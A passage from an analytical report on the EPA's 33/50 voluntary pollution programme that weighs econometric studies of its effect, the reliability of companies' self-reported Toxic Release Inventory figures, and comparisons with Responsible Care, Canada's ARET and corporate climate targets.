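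Zhang and Khanna assume that scrutiny rises faster with emissions than the other two terms do. This implies an emissions threshold above which members emit less than they would have outside the programme. Members just below the threshold cut their emissions, but by less than if they had stayed out. The smallest members emit more than they did before the programme existed, because joining reduces the pressure on them. If nobody scrutinised members, *G* would be zero and every member would emit more than before the programme.

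The data cover 8,670 plants in 11 industries from 1991 to 1996, with 39,201 yearly observations. Zhang and Khanna tried every possible emissions threshold and kept the one that best explained which plants joined. The threshold was about 81,000 pounds a year for plants that joined in 1991. Consistent with the model, plants with higher emissions were more likely to join if they were below the threshold and less likely to join if they were above it. Zhang and Khanna used each plant's estimated probability of joining as an instrument and measured the effect of joining on releases separately for large and small plants.

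Among plants that joined in 1991, those above the threshold had releases 55% lower than if they had not joined, while those below it had releases 113% higher. The 113% increase applies to small quantities, so it is less serious than it sounds. A plant that would have released 10,000 pounds releases about 11,000 more, whereas one that would have released 500,000 pounds releases about 275,000 less.

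Zhang and Khanna's finding for large plants is more consistent than their finding for small ones. In every version of their model, large members' releases were between 55% and 69% lower than non-members'. For small plants that joined in 1991, releases were between 52% and 144% higher. When plants that joined in later years are included, small members' releases are 17% lower in the main version, higher in another, and about the same as non-members' in a third. The threshold for plants that joined in 1992 could lie anywhere between about 1,100 pounds and 1.5 million pounds, a range too wide to be of much use.

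The estimated average effect for all members also depends on the model. It is 43% in the main version but 11% if Zhang and Khanna leave the previous year's emissions out of their model of who joins. The 55% estimate for large plants has the same problem as Innes and Sam's 45%. If joining cut members' 1995 releases by 55%, those releases would otherwise have been slightly higher than in 1990, while non-members cut theirs by more than a third.

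These figures come from the 2020 working paper. Zhang and Khanna (2024), the published article of the same title, still argues that scrutiny determines whether members free-ride, but its abstract gives no estimates. According to Penn State's summary, *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact*, only major polluters in the programme cut their releases relative to non-members, and smaller members' releases sometimes rose. The summary also reports that average pollution levels did not differ much between members and non-members, which is hard to reconcile with the working paper's average reductions of 25% to 43%. The contrast between large and small polluters therefore remains in the published work, but the 55% and 113% figures are best treated as provisional.

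Zhang and Khanna infer scrutiny from a plant's size rather than measuring it directly. Large plants may also have had cheaper ways to cut each pound of toxic releases, or been more exposed to the coming air pollution rules. The results are consistent with public attention making large members keep their pledges, but they don't rule out these simpler explanations.

### Why companies joined and kept their pledges

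EPA could not punish companies for staying out, yet 1,294 joined. If joining cost them money, they may have done it because they expected the alternative to be a law that would cost them more. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli made this argument about voluntary pollution cuts in 1998, and Innes and Sam found some support for it. Companies with plants in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were more likely to join, perhaps because new rules were a more credible threat there.

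However, a threat of regulation affects every polluter. Companies outside a programme benefit if its members' cuts persuade the government to hold off on regulating, and they also have reason to start cutting releases before any rules arrive. If this theory is right, the difference between members and non-members should be modest and should fade. In EPA's totals, it had disappeared by 1996.

Innes and Sam argue that companies joined to get easier treatment from inspectors. EPA had denied offering this, and in 1992 it described joining as "enforcement neutral". But Innes and Sam found that companies that had recently faced enforcement action under the Clean Air Act were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. They then tracked inspections and enforcement at 1,257 plants. By 1995, joining had reduced inspections by 26% to 37%, depending on the model, and the likelihood of enforcement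 action by 44%.

These results control for the plant's releases in the previous year, so they can't be explained only by inspectors visiting plants less often once they had become cleaner. They are much stronger evidence than the handful of fines from 1993 that Arora and Cason examined, but they don't prove that EPA broke its promise. The data include inspections by state authorities, who had made no such promise and may well have sent their inspectors elsewhere once a company had pledged to improve. Members may also have become better at complying in ways that the data don't capture.

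Releases dropped in 1992, but inspections did not clearly fall until 1993. This looks more like a reward for cutting releases than for joining, and it would have given members a reason to keep their pledges. If Innes and Sam are right, 33/50 was less purely voluntary than it appeared, because part of its effect depended on companies wanting relief from inspections and penalties.

Reputation is the other main explanation. Khanna and Damon found that public recognition and the chance to avoid future liabilities and compliance costs gave companies strong incentives to join. Innes and Sam, however, found that companies selling directly to consumers were no more likely to join than others, and they doubt that the wider public noticed who the members were. In one version of their model, companies were more likely to join if activists were organising boycotts in their industry. This suggests that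 companies cared more about avoiding bad publicity than about winning business with good publicity. The story of the newspaper advertisement that named the largest polluters also fits this explanation.

### After the programme ended

EPA ended 33/50 after 1995 and stopped issuing the certificates and progress reports. If members had cut their releases only for the recognition, one might expect the gap between them and other companies to close. Bi and Khanna followed plants for a couple of years after the programme and, according to McGuire and colleagues, found no evidence of a continuing effect.

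Hoang and colleagues followed about 20,000 plants for much longer, up to 2013. In their basic comparison, the programme lowered members' toxicity-weighted releases by 25% in 1991–95, 33% in 1996–2004 and 28% in 2005–13. All three figures are relative to the years before the programme, and the differences between them are not statistically significant, so they show a lasting gap rather than a series of new cuts. Using the first mailing as an instrument raises the estimates to 66% during the programme and over 90% afterwards, which is hard to believe. A method that allows each year's releases to depend on the previous year's gives much weaker estimates, but it fails a standard statistical test.

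Results for other chemicals give a stronger reason to doubt that the programme caused the lasting gap. Hoang and colleagues ran the same comparison on toxic chemicals that 33/50 did not cover, and found reductions of 10%, 26% and 58% over the three periods. They think that members applied what they had learned to other chemicals, which may be partly true. But by 2005–13, ten years or more after the programme had ended, the apparent effect on the other chemicals was twice the effect on the 17 that the programme covered. It seems more likely that the companies that joined in the 1990s differed from the rest in ways that continued to affect their releases.

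The 2017 article looks instead at how about 12,000 plants dealt with their waste. While the programme ran, joining made a plant 9 percentage points more likely to adopt a measure to prevent waste in the target chemicals, and 35 points more likely to treat waste after creating it. From 1996 to 2004, members were 5 points less likely than non-members to adopt preventive measures, but still 31 points more likely to treat their waste. This agrees with EPA's totals, which show that factories reduced releases mostly by treating more waste. Treatment equipment keeps working after the programme ends, whereas finding new ways to prevent waste takes continuing effort. EPA has no figures on these practices from before 1991, so McGuire and colleagues could not check whether members already used them more than non-members did.

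### What the studies take from the TRI

All of these studies use the figures that companies are required to report to the TRI. Vidovic and Khanna chose 33/50 partly because of this requirement, since companies that disclose their emissions voluntarily can pick what to reveal. Hoang and colleagues also see an advantage in regulators monitoring whether companies report, although the companies' estimates can still be wrong.

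If a plant overstates its releases by 20% every year, the percentage change from one year to the next is still correct. But an error that changes at about the time a company joins would distort the comparison. A company that has just promised to halve its releases has a good reason to re-examine how it estimates them, and a new estimate could be lower even if actual releases had not fallen. Researchers would count that reduction as an effect of joining, even if they followed the same plant over time, used an instrumental variable or modelled which companies join. These studies don't test whether the reports were accurate, so at best they show that joining changed what companies reported.

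## How far the reported releases can be trusted

The companies supplied the figures behind every result so far. In 1994 GAO examined whether anyone had checked these figures and found that neither EPA nor the states were required to do so. Its audit covered the whole TRI, in which reported on-site releases fell by 1.7 billion pounds, or 35%, between 1988 and 1992. GAO selected the facilities in Texas, Louisiana and Virginia that had reported the largest reductions, asked state officials to document how each had come about, and reviewed EPA's earlier studies of the data, but it took no measurements of its own.

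The officials found real improvements. One plant had installed new burners and cut its chlorine releases by 27 million pounds. A Virginia company had stopped releasing dichloromethane, one of the 33/50 chemicals, by switching to a nontoxic substance. But the officials learned of these improvements mostly by asking the companies. They also found large reductions that had little to do with pollution control.

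### Reductions on paper

In 1989 EPA changed its instructions so that facilities could report ammonium sulphate as ammonia, the part that concerned it. Reported releases of ammonium sulphate fell from over 600 million pounds in 1988 to 17.7 million in 1990, while those of ammonia rose by about 190 million. This produced a net reduction, on paper only, of about 400 million pounds, more than 27% of the reduction in all TRI releases between 1988 and 1991.

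Ammonium sulphate was not one of the 17 chemicals, so the change in instructions did not affect the 33/50 total, but it may have distorted the comparison between the 17 and other chemicals. If the broader group of other chemicals in EPA's 1995 update included ammonium sulphate, the change accounts for about 8 percentage points of that group's 24% fall before the programme. The remaining 16 percentage points are close to the 14% fall in the narrower group that EPA used in its final report, which is a good reason to prefer the narrower group.

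Changes in estimating methods are harder to trace. EPA told facilities to use the best method available, but they could switch methods from year to year. According to GAO's companion report, the estimates were often rough because some manufacturers ran more than 100 processes for a changing mix of products, and many had no system for tracking how much of each chemical went into each product and how much became waste.

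An EPA-funded study found that 24% of the facilities in its sample had changed their estimating method between 1989 and 1990. Some of these changes raised the reported figures and others lowered them, with a net fall of 27%. In its account of the study, GAO doesn't say what the 27% is a percentage of. It is very unlikely to be the national total, since releases of the 17 chemicals and of the other reported chemicals each fell by only about 15% in the two years from 1988. The study sampled facilities that had reported changes in their waste, which were probably more likely than others to have switched methods.

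One Virginia facility reported that its methanol releases had dropped from 6.1 million pounds to 2.4 million in a single year. State officials found that the drop came entirely from a change in the estimating method. Of 23 Virginia facilities with significant reductions, nine had changed their method, and those nine reported cuts of nearly 7.5 million pounds. In Louisiana, the chemical industry's association identified 19 facilities where a new method explained at least part of the change in reported air releases. Eleven had reported decreases and eight increases.

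*Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes how the paper industry adopted new estimates for 1994 that raised some mills' reported methanol emissions tenfold. Such increases suggest that many companies weren't switching methods to look cleaner. But an honest correction can also create a false reduction. If a factory released 60,000 pounds in 1988 but reported 100,000, and later measured its releases properly and reported 60,000, its latest figure would be right but the apparent 40% fall would not have happened.

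Reductions that existed only on paper continued after 33/50. EPA announced a small fall in toxic releases for 2004, but OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions* points out that, by EPA's own analysis, most of the fall came from a change in the reporting rules for mines. Without that change, releases would have risen slightly.

### Accurate figures that mislead

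A factory that makes less usually pollutes less and correctly reports lower releases. In the EPA-funded study, changes in production lowered reported releases by a net 18%. One Virginia facility attributed a 474,000-pound drop in acetone releases entirely to lower output. GAO counted such reductions as temporary because they can disappear when business recovers. Facilities had to report changes in their output, but EPA did not adjust its totals for them.

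Closures had a larger effect. Virginia's air releases fell by 60 million pounds between 1988 and 1991. More than half of that drop came from one plant that the state had forced to shut, where carbon disulphide releases went from 34 million pounds to zero. The plant's neighbours certainly benefited, but the reduction isn't evidence that disclosure or voluntary pledges work.

Reporting thresholds can make a reduction look larger than it was, even when every form is correct. A factory had to report a chemical only if it manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent in a year and all of it evaporates. If the factory cuts its use to 9,900 pounds the next year, its reported releases drop from 10,500 pounds to nothing, although its real releases have fallen by only 6%. *What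 do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) uses Massachusetts data to examine how such thresholds affect conclusions about companies' environmental performance.

Among the 17 chemicals, the solvent TCA is a likely place to find this effect, because factories filed 3,424 fewer forms on it for 1995 than for 1990. If each missing form meant 10,000 pounds of unreported releases, the total would be 34 million pounds, a modest part of the 159-million-pound fall in the two ozone-depleting chemicals. The real figure is probably much lower, since the coming production ban must have led many factories to stop using TCA.

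GAO's earlier report, *More Comprehensive Data and Better Public Outreach Needed*, estimated that 10,000 or more factories should have reported but didn't. GAO asked Congress to give EPA explicit authority to inspect facilities, but nobody introduced a bill. The missing factories probably made little difference to the totals. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) cites a study of an enforcement drive in Minnesota. The drive uncovered many companies that had not filed, but they were mostly small polluters. Companies that start filing late also raise later totals, which makes a reduction look smaller.

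### How much of the reduction was on paper

The best evidence on the size of the problem comes from a Hampshire Research Institute telephone survey of plants that had reported large changes. Natan and Miller described the survey in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998). According to Currie and Schmieder, changes in operations and production levels explained over 90% of the reductions in releases.

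The result for total waste, which includes what factories recycle and treat, was much worse. Harrison and Antweiler (1999), in *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information*, cite Natan and Miller's finding that more than half of the reported reductions in waste came from changes in reporting rather than from less waste. Graham and Miller explain that this can happen when a factory reports an activity as recycling one year and reclassifies it the next as part of the production process, which it doesn't have to report.

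The finding on releases is more relevant to 33/50. But the programme did not count waste sent for recycling, so reclassifying a shipment as recycling could lower a company's total. Officials believe that confusion over what counted as recycling led facilities to overstate their off-site transfers in the first year of Canada's inventory, 1993.

GAO's evidence on estimating methods and the Hampshire survey conflict less than they first appear to, because they seem to cover different years. GAO's figures are for 1989 and 1990, when factories had been filing these reports for only a few years and many were presumably still improving their methods. Graham and Miller, apparently referring to the same survey as Harrison and Antweiler, date its findings on waste to 1991–94. If changes in method were most common early on, they affected the fall from 1988 more than the fall from 1990, which is the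 better measure of the programme's effect. However, both sets of findings depend on companies explaining their own figures, and a company that might readily mention a new formula on the telephone would be very unlikely to admit making a number up.

EPA's own checks have a similar weakness. EPA has occasionally surveyed facilities to see whether they had applied the thresholds and calculated their releases correctly, but its *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes these surveys as voluntary and confidential. They can reveal common mistakes, but a company that had knowingly falsified its figures could decline to take part. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* says the agency now also screens incoming reports for likely errors and contacts facilities about them. Such screening ought to catch a jump like Utah's in 1990. Harrison and Antweiler cite an estimate that EPA inspected only about 3% of the reports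 it received each year.

### Comparisons with outside measurements

A better way to test a company's figures is to measure the pollution independently. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air releases that plants reported with concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA monitors. They found that large drops in reported releases did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations.

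This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the reports were wrong. A monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby, and Graham and Miller cite government reports that attribute most toxic air pollution to vehicles and small businesses, which don't report to the TRI. If a factory is responsible for a fifth of the toluene at a monitor and actually halves its releases, the concentration there falls by only a tenth.

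Monitors at a plant's boundary give a clearer picture of what that plant emits. The blog beSpacific quotes a ProPublica investigation into plants that had to monitor their air temporarily. Levels of a potent carcinogen at a steel industry plant near Pittsburgh were more than 30 times higher than estimated, and levels of another toxic chemical at a chemical plant in Louisiana were 156 times higher. These were only two of the 20 plants that had to monitor, so they do not indicate the average error across thousands of factories, but they show how wrong an estimate can be when nobody measures. Currie and Schmieder also cite a 2007 study that found systematic under-reporting in the aluminium industry.

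Measurements can also show that companies have reported too much. City sewerage agencies monitor what factories send down the drain, and AMSA, their association, compared this monitoring with the TRI. One common error was to report all the acid used to neutralise wastewater as a release, although EPA's instructions were to report zero if the treated water reached a pH of 6 or above. A company that later corrected this mistake would appear to have made a large cut in its releases.

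### What first digits can reveal

De Marchi and Hamilton also looked for signs of inaccuracy in the reported numbers themselves. In many datasets that range from very small to very large figures, about 30% of figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures that begin with the digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

This pattern arises, for example, when a quantity grows at a steady rate. It has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so its first digit is 1 for far longer than it is 9. More generally, if the logarithms of a set of figures are spread evenly, the share of figures that begin with *d* is log₁₀(*d* + 1) − log₁₀(*d*), which equals the formula above. People who invent figures tend not to reproduce this pattern.

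In the concentrations recorded by EPA's monitors for some chemicals, 1 was the most common first digit and each higher digit was rarer than the last. De Marchi and Hamilton expected the companies' figures for these chemicals to show a similar pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not, so De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates of their air emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals. Of the two, only lead was among the 17 chemicals in the 33/50 programme.

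Honest rounding can produce an odd pattern of digits. An engineer who rounds an estimate of 1,870 pounds to 2,000, for example, changes its first digit. Economists who studied lead in drinking water warn that existing methods "can mistake rounding for manipulation", according to UMass Amherst. The test can also miss serious errors. If every factory reported exactly half of what it released, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because halving shifts all the logarithms by the same amount.

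Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law to compare lead reports from before and after EPA tightened its rules in 2001. By this measure, the reports became significantly more accurate, even though companies apparently faced a lower risk of an audit and smaller expected penalties. Zahran and colleagues suggest that companies had invested in better reporting systems to meet the new requirements, and that the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead. But the new rule also lowered the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds, which brought in many smaller sources. A wider range of quantities can fit Benford's law better even if no individual report is more accurate. Even if reporting did improve after 2001, that doesn't make the lead figures from the 33/50 years more trustworthy, and if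 anything it suggests that they were less accurate than they could have been.

Osiecki and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable result in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*. They tested the total releases of 7,684 facilities, which ranged from one pound to 886 million pounds. On average, the share of facilities whose total began with a given digit was within about a third of a percentage point of the share Benford's Law predicts. They take this close fit as evidence against widespread errors or manipulation.

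That conclusion is too strong. They tested each site's total for all chemicals, so bad figures for one or two chemicals could easily go unnoticed. They also didn't compare the reports with monitor readings, and their data came from long after 33/50 had ended. Their result is compatible with De Marchi and Hamilton's finding on lead and nitric acid.

### Whether fewer pounds meant less harm

Totals by weight can mislead even when they are accurate. Harrison and Antweiler found that the weight of on-site releases in Canada's National Pollutant Release Inventory fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998. When they multiplied the weight of each chemical by a score for its long-term toxicity to humans, the total rose by 9%.

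Suppose, for example, that a factory releases 100 pounds of a chemical with a toxicity score of 1 and one pound of another with a score of 100. The total weight is 101 pounds, and multiplying each weight by its score gives a weighted total of 200. If the factory cuts releases of the less toxic chemical to 69 pounds but releases of the more toxic one rise to 1.5 pounds, the total weight falls by 30% to 70.5 pounds, while the weighted total rises to 219.

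Where the chemicals went also changed. In Canada, releases to surface water fell by 85%, but releases to air rose by 13%, releases to land by 34%, and underground injection by 77%. Facilities sent 1% less waste by weight elsewhere for disposal or storage, but 234% more after adjusting for toxicity.

The weighted figures also have serious limits. Harrison and Antweiler weighted releases to air using toxicity scores for inhaled chemicals, and all other releases using scores for swallowed chemicals. A pound of metal in a landfill therefore counted as much as a pound in a river, although far less of the metal in the landfill might reach anyone. The scores also leave out immediate poisoning, damage to wildlife and the number of people living nearby. The 234% increase in particular is better evidence that the waste became more toxic than that it did more harm to people.

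Harrison and Antweiler (2003) conclude in *Incentives for pollution abatement* that direct regulation of a fairly small number of polluters produced the vast majority of Canada's reductions. Ten facilities accounted for 73% of the reduction in the weight of releases among those that reported in both 1993 and 1998, and about half came from Kronos Canada, the Quebec plant that had faced enforcement action. In the working paper version, they add that facilities only threatened with regulation cut their toxicity-weighted releases considerably less than comparable regulated facilities. This counts against the theory that companies make voluntary cuts mainly to head off new laws, at least in Canada.

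The 33/50 programme probably did not have the same outcome as Canada's inventory. EPA considered all the programme's chemicals a priority, and in Innes and Sam's toxicity-weighted data for manufacturers, releases fell substantially among both members and non-members. But those figures cover only the target chemicals. About 70,000 chemicals were in commercial use at the time. The vast majority were not on the TRI's list, so a switch to one of them would not show up in its data.

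Currie and Schmieder provide some evidence that the reported reductions did reduce harm. They matched TRI air releases from 1988 to 1999 with birth and death records for large US counties, allowing for differences between counties and for national trends. When a county's reported releases were higher, babies tended to be born earlier and lighter. The effect was larger for chemicals that can damage a developing child than for other toxic chemicals, and larger for leaks near the ground than for smokestack emissions, which travel further and are more likely to have been treated.

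This pattern would be very hard to explain if the reports had been mostly false. Reported releases of toluene, one of the main 33/50 chemicals, fell from 340 pounds per square mile to about 75 in these counties. Currie and Schmieder estimate that this led to about 220 fewer infant deaths in 2000. The estimate depends on their statistical model, and a local factory closure can affect families' health in other ways. But the study suggests that the reported fall in toluene was largely real and that it mattered for infant health.

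### How these checks bear on the 33/50 total

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking companies why their figures changed (GAO, Natan and Miller) | New definitions, new estimating methods and lower output | False answers, and errors that the company hasn't noticed |
| EPA's site surveys | Mistakes in calculations and in applying thresholds | Problems at companies that decline to take part |
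| Air monitors (De Marchi and Hamilton) | Reported cuts with no matching fall in the air | Which source is responsible, and anything released to water or land |
| First-digit tests | Some invented figures | Figures that are all too low by the same proportion |
| Toxicity weights (Harrison and Antweiler) | A shift towards more dangerous chemicals | Errors in the reported pounds, and how many people were exposed |

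None of these checks tests the 33/50 total directly. GAO's most dramatic cases involved ammonium sulphate, methanol and carbon disulphide, which were not target chemicals. The lead figures failed the first-digit test, but solvents and other organic chemicals made up most of the programme's total by weight, so even large errors in the lead figures would barely change it.

A fairly small reporting error could mean that the programme missed its goal. Companies reported releases of 672 million pounds for 1995, against a goal of 748 million. If they reported 1988 correctly but understated 1995 by just over 10%, actual releases did not halve. The Hampshire survey found that real changes explained over 90% of the reductions in releases, so nearly a tenth of the reductions could have existed only on paper. Removing a tenth of the 824-million-pound reduction would add 82 million pounds to the 1995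 total, bringing it to about 755 million, slightly above the goal. A large real reduction is therefore likely, but it is uncertain whether it exceeded 50%.

The estimated effect of joining the programme is even less reliable. Harrison's method gives an extra reduction of 139 million pounds for members. If a tenth of members' total reduction since 1990 existed only on paper, and none of non-members' did, the extra reduction shrinks to about 99 million. If a tenth of both groups' reductions existed only on paper, it shrinks by only a tenth. GAO's figures on estimating methods do not separate members from non-members, so they cannot be used to tell which case is closer to the truth.

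## Other voluntary schemes, with and without outside checks

Despite its faults, the TRI gave researchers the same kind of figures for 33/50 members and non-members. Few other voluntary schemes had comparable data. Some had compulsory reporting but no numerical goals, and others had goals but let companies decide what to report. In a few, outsiders checked the companies' work. The schemes covered different industries, periods and pollutants, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of outside checks, but it can show which kinds of check have accompanied real improvement.

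### Responsible Care before certification

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the closest comparison, because its members reported to the same inventory as 33/50 members but had made very different promises. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created the programme in October 1989 to repair the industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, partly because of the Bhopal disaster. Polls also showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies hurt careful ones too.

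Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes described what companies should do but set no targets for results. The pollution prevention code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could in practice meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

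Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled anyone for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules were part of the reason, because they often restrict how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

King and Lenox tested the programme with TRI reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the smallest spill that must be reported by law. That threshold is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for a fairly benign one such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

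King and Lenox then estimated the normal yearly release, *E*\*, for a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry. They subtracted this from the plant's actual release, *E*, and put the result, its relative emissions (*E* − *E*\*), on a standard scale. A company improved on this measure only if it outpaced its own branch of the industry. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated every company's progress.

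Members started out dirtier than other companies of the same size and type, and then improved more slowly. The evidence for slower improvement is weaker, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company or plant. However, few companies joined or left after 1990, so that analysis had few membership changes to study. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

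Economists later studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using instrumental variables to deal with self-selection. They estimated that members' plants had 15.9% higher toxicity-weighted pollution and 15.1% higher pollution intensity than equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the gap in pollution amounts to nearly four years of normal progress. One of their instruments was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. This instrument is valid only if long-standing members would otherwise have polluted as much as other companies. King and Lenox found that members started out dirtier, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

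King and Lenox explain that a promise to improve could make pollution worse by acting as a kind of insurance for members. After an accident, a member can say that it was following accepted practice, and if outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, they may put less pressure on all of them. Zhang and Khanna give much the same explanation for the small plants that seemed to make less effort after joining 33/50.

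Khanna and Damon found that 33/50 did reduce releases in the same industry, though their finding is disputed. Many 33/50 members had pledged a specific figure, which might explain the different result, but the comparison rests on two studies that used different methods.

### What certification changed

The association, by then the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification compulsory from 2005. LRQA, which sells this certification, still describes it as mandatory for council members on its web page *RC 14001:2015*. According to *RC14001 & RCMS*, a web page from another certifier, DNV, the certificate covers a policy, goals, defined responsibilities, monitoring and measurement, corrective action, management review and performance improvement.

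This change in the rule about checking made a useful test because the companies, the industry and the inventory stayed the same. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' plants with others in the US chemical industry before and after the change. They found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions, and the result held under several sets of assumptions about self-selection.

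*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents, using 10,315 observations from 1,136 facilities over the same years.

The most likely reason is that the certifiers examined how companies were managed rather than how much they emitted. Harrison describes audits under the Canadian version of Responsible Care that checked only whether a facility had every part of the required management system. The American certificate covers monitoring and measurement, so a certifier would presumably check whether a company tracks its releases, but a company can track its releases well without reducing them.

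The two studies are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. A test would have to compare companies whose management systems were certified with companies whose emissions an outsider had measured, and Responsible Care offered only the first kind. There are other possible explanations. Many members may have had adequate systems before 2005, and some non-members may have adopted similar ones, such as those based on the international standard ISO 14001. Certification could have led companies to count their releases more thoroughly, which would have raised reported releases and hidden a real cut. Serious accidents are also rare, so even a worthwhile reduction would be hard to detect. The certifiers were also working for the companies they certified, which can affect what they find.

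The results therefore don't show that outside checks are useless. They do count against assuming that a certificate means lower emissions.

### Schemes with no common inventory

King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because of the TRI. In many industries, they write, "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". The US Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry let companies choose what to report. They could register emissions cuts from individual projects, so an electricity company could claim credit for a wind farm while burning more coal elsewhere. Kim and Lyon found in 2011 that participants had reported reductions while their total emissions rose. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) reports that non-participants' emissions fell.

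Such a registry could give a false overall impression even if every entry in it were accurate. Kim and Lyon could see this only because they had figures for companies' total emissions as well as for the cuts that companies chose to register.

Canada's ARET scheme (Accelerated Reduction/Elimination of Toxics) had more ambitious targets than 33/50. Launched in 1994, it called for a 90% cut by 2000 in discharges of some 30 chemicals that were toxic, long-lasting and prone to build up in living things, and a 50% cut for 87 others. As in 33/50, companies didn't have to commit to the full cuts. By the end of 1998, 316 facilities had submitted plans, and reported discharges were 67% below base-year levels.

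But each facility could choose any year after 1987 as its base year. Suppose a plant's discharges vary between 80 and 120 tonnes a year with no trend. If it picks a 120-tonne year as its base, a later year of 100 tonnes counts as a 17% reduction. According to Harrison, ARET's figures show that facilities had made roughly half of the 67% cut before the scheme began. Canada also already regulated the substances that made up a quarter of base-year emissions.

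If half of the cut came before the scheme's launch in 1994, discharges still halved over the next four years, from about 66% of the base level to 33% in 1998. It is uncertain whether they really fell that much, because nobody outside the companies had to verify their figures, and Canada's compulsory inventory covered only half of the chemicals.

Even ARET collected results, which put it ahead of most European agreements of the time. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission review of 137 voluntary environmental agreements. In 118 of them, companies had no duty to report monitoring results, and in 47 they had no duty to monitor at all. Outsiders therefore had little means of finding out whether these agreements worked. In a Commission survey, about two thirds of industry respondents said the main benefit of such agreements was the chance to avoid or postpone regulation.

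EPA's National Environmental Performance Track, launched in 2000, was meant to be more selective. Facilities needed a good compliance record and an environmental management system to join. They set their own goals and reported their own progress, and in return EPA recognised them publicly and made them a low priority for routine inspections. EPA closed the programme in 2009, after its inspector general and others had questioned whether the members were environmental leaders.

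### Corporate climate targets

Companies have since made climate pledges on a much larger scale than 33/50. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. Most of these targets have years to run, but a large group of earlier ones expired in 2020.

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced the outcomes of companies' emissions targets using data from CDP, an organisation that surveys companies about their emissions. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of those from the energy it bought. Of 1,041 companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their target, 88 (8%) reported missing it, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on it before it ended.

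Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) found that Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived. The airline had two new targets instead, for 2025 and 2045.

Some companies dropped a target to adopt a harder one, so a missing target doesn't always mean failure. But where Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from a company's disclosed emissions, 63% of the missing targets would have failed. If that rate held for all 320 companies, about 290 of the 1,041 missed their targets, or 28% instead of 8%. The real share may be higher, because the sample leaves out companies that stopped answering CDP and the successes are self-reported.

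Companies that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. Only 26 of them acknowledged the failure in their sustainability reports, and the media reported on three, all of which had admitted it. Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, the tone of media coverage or the companies' environmental ratings. Yet announcing the targets had improved both ratings and coverage. A company could therefore benefit from a pledge it later broke, provided that it did not disclose the failure.

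Under 33/50, companies gained less by keeping quiet about missed pledges. EPA had their compulsory reports and could see that about a quarter of the companies whose pledges it could check had fallen short.

However, Jiang and colleagues also found that companies were less likely to report success in countries that made environmental disclosure mandatory, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. Companies under closer scrutiny may prefer dropping a target to missing it in public, or companies elsewhere may find it easier to claim a success they haven't had. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but neither supports relying on voluntary reports.

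Good emissions data would still not settle whether a target made any difference. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) explain why with a simple model in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*. A company cuts emissions until the cost of cutting another tonne exceeds the gain. That gain might come from avoiding a carbon price, *p*, or from a private benefit, *b*, such as goodwill from investors. If *p* and *b* are equal, the company's emissions are the same in either case.

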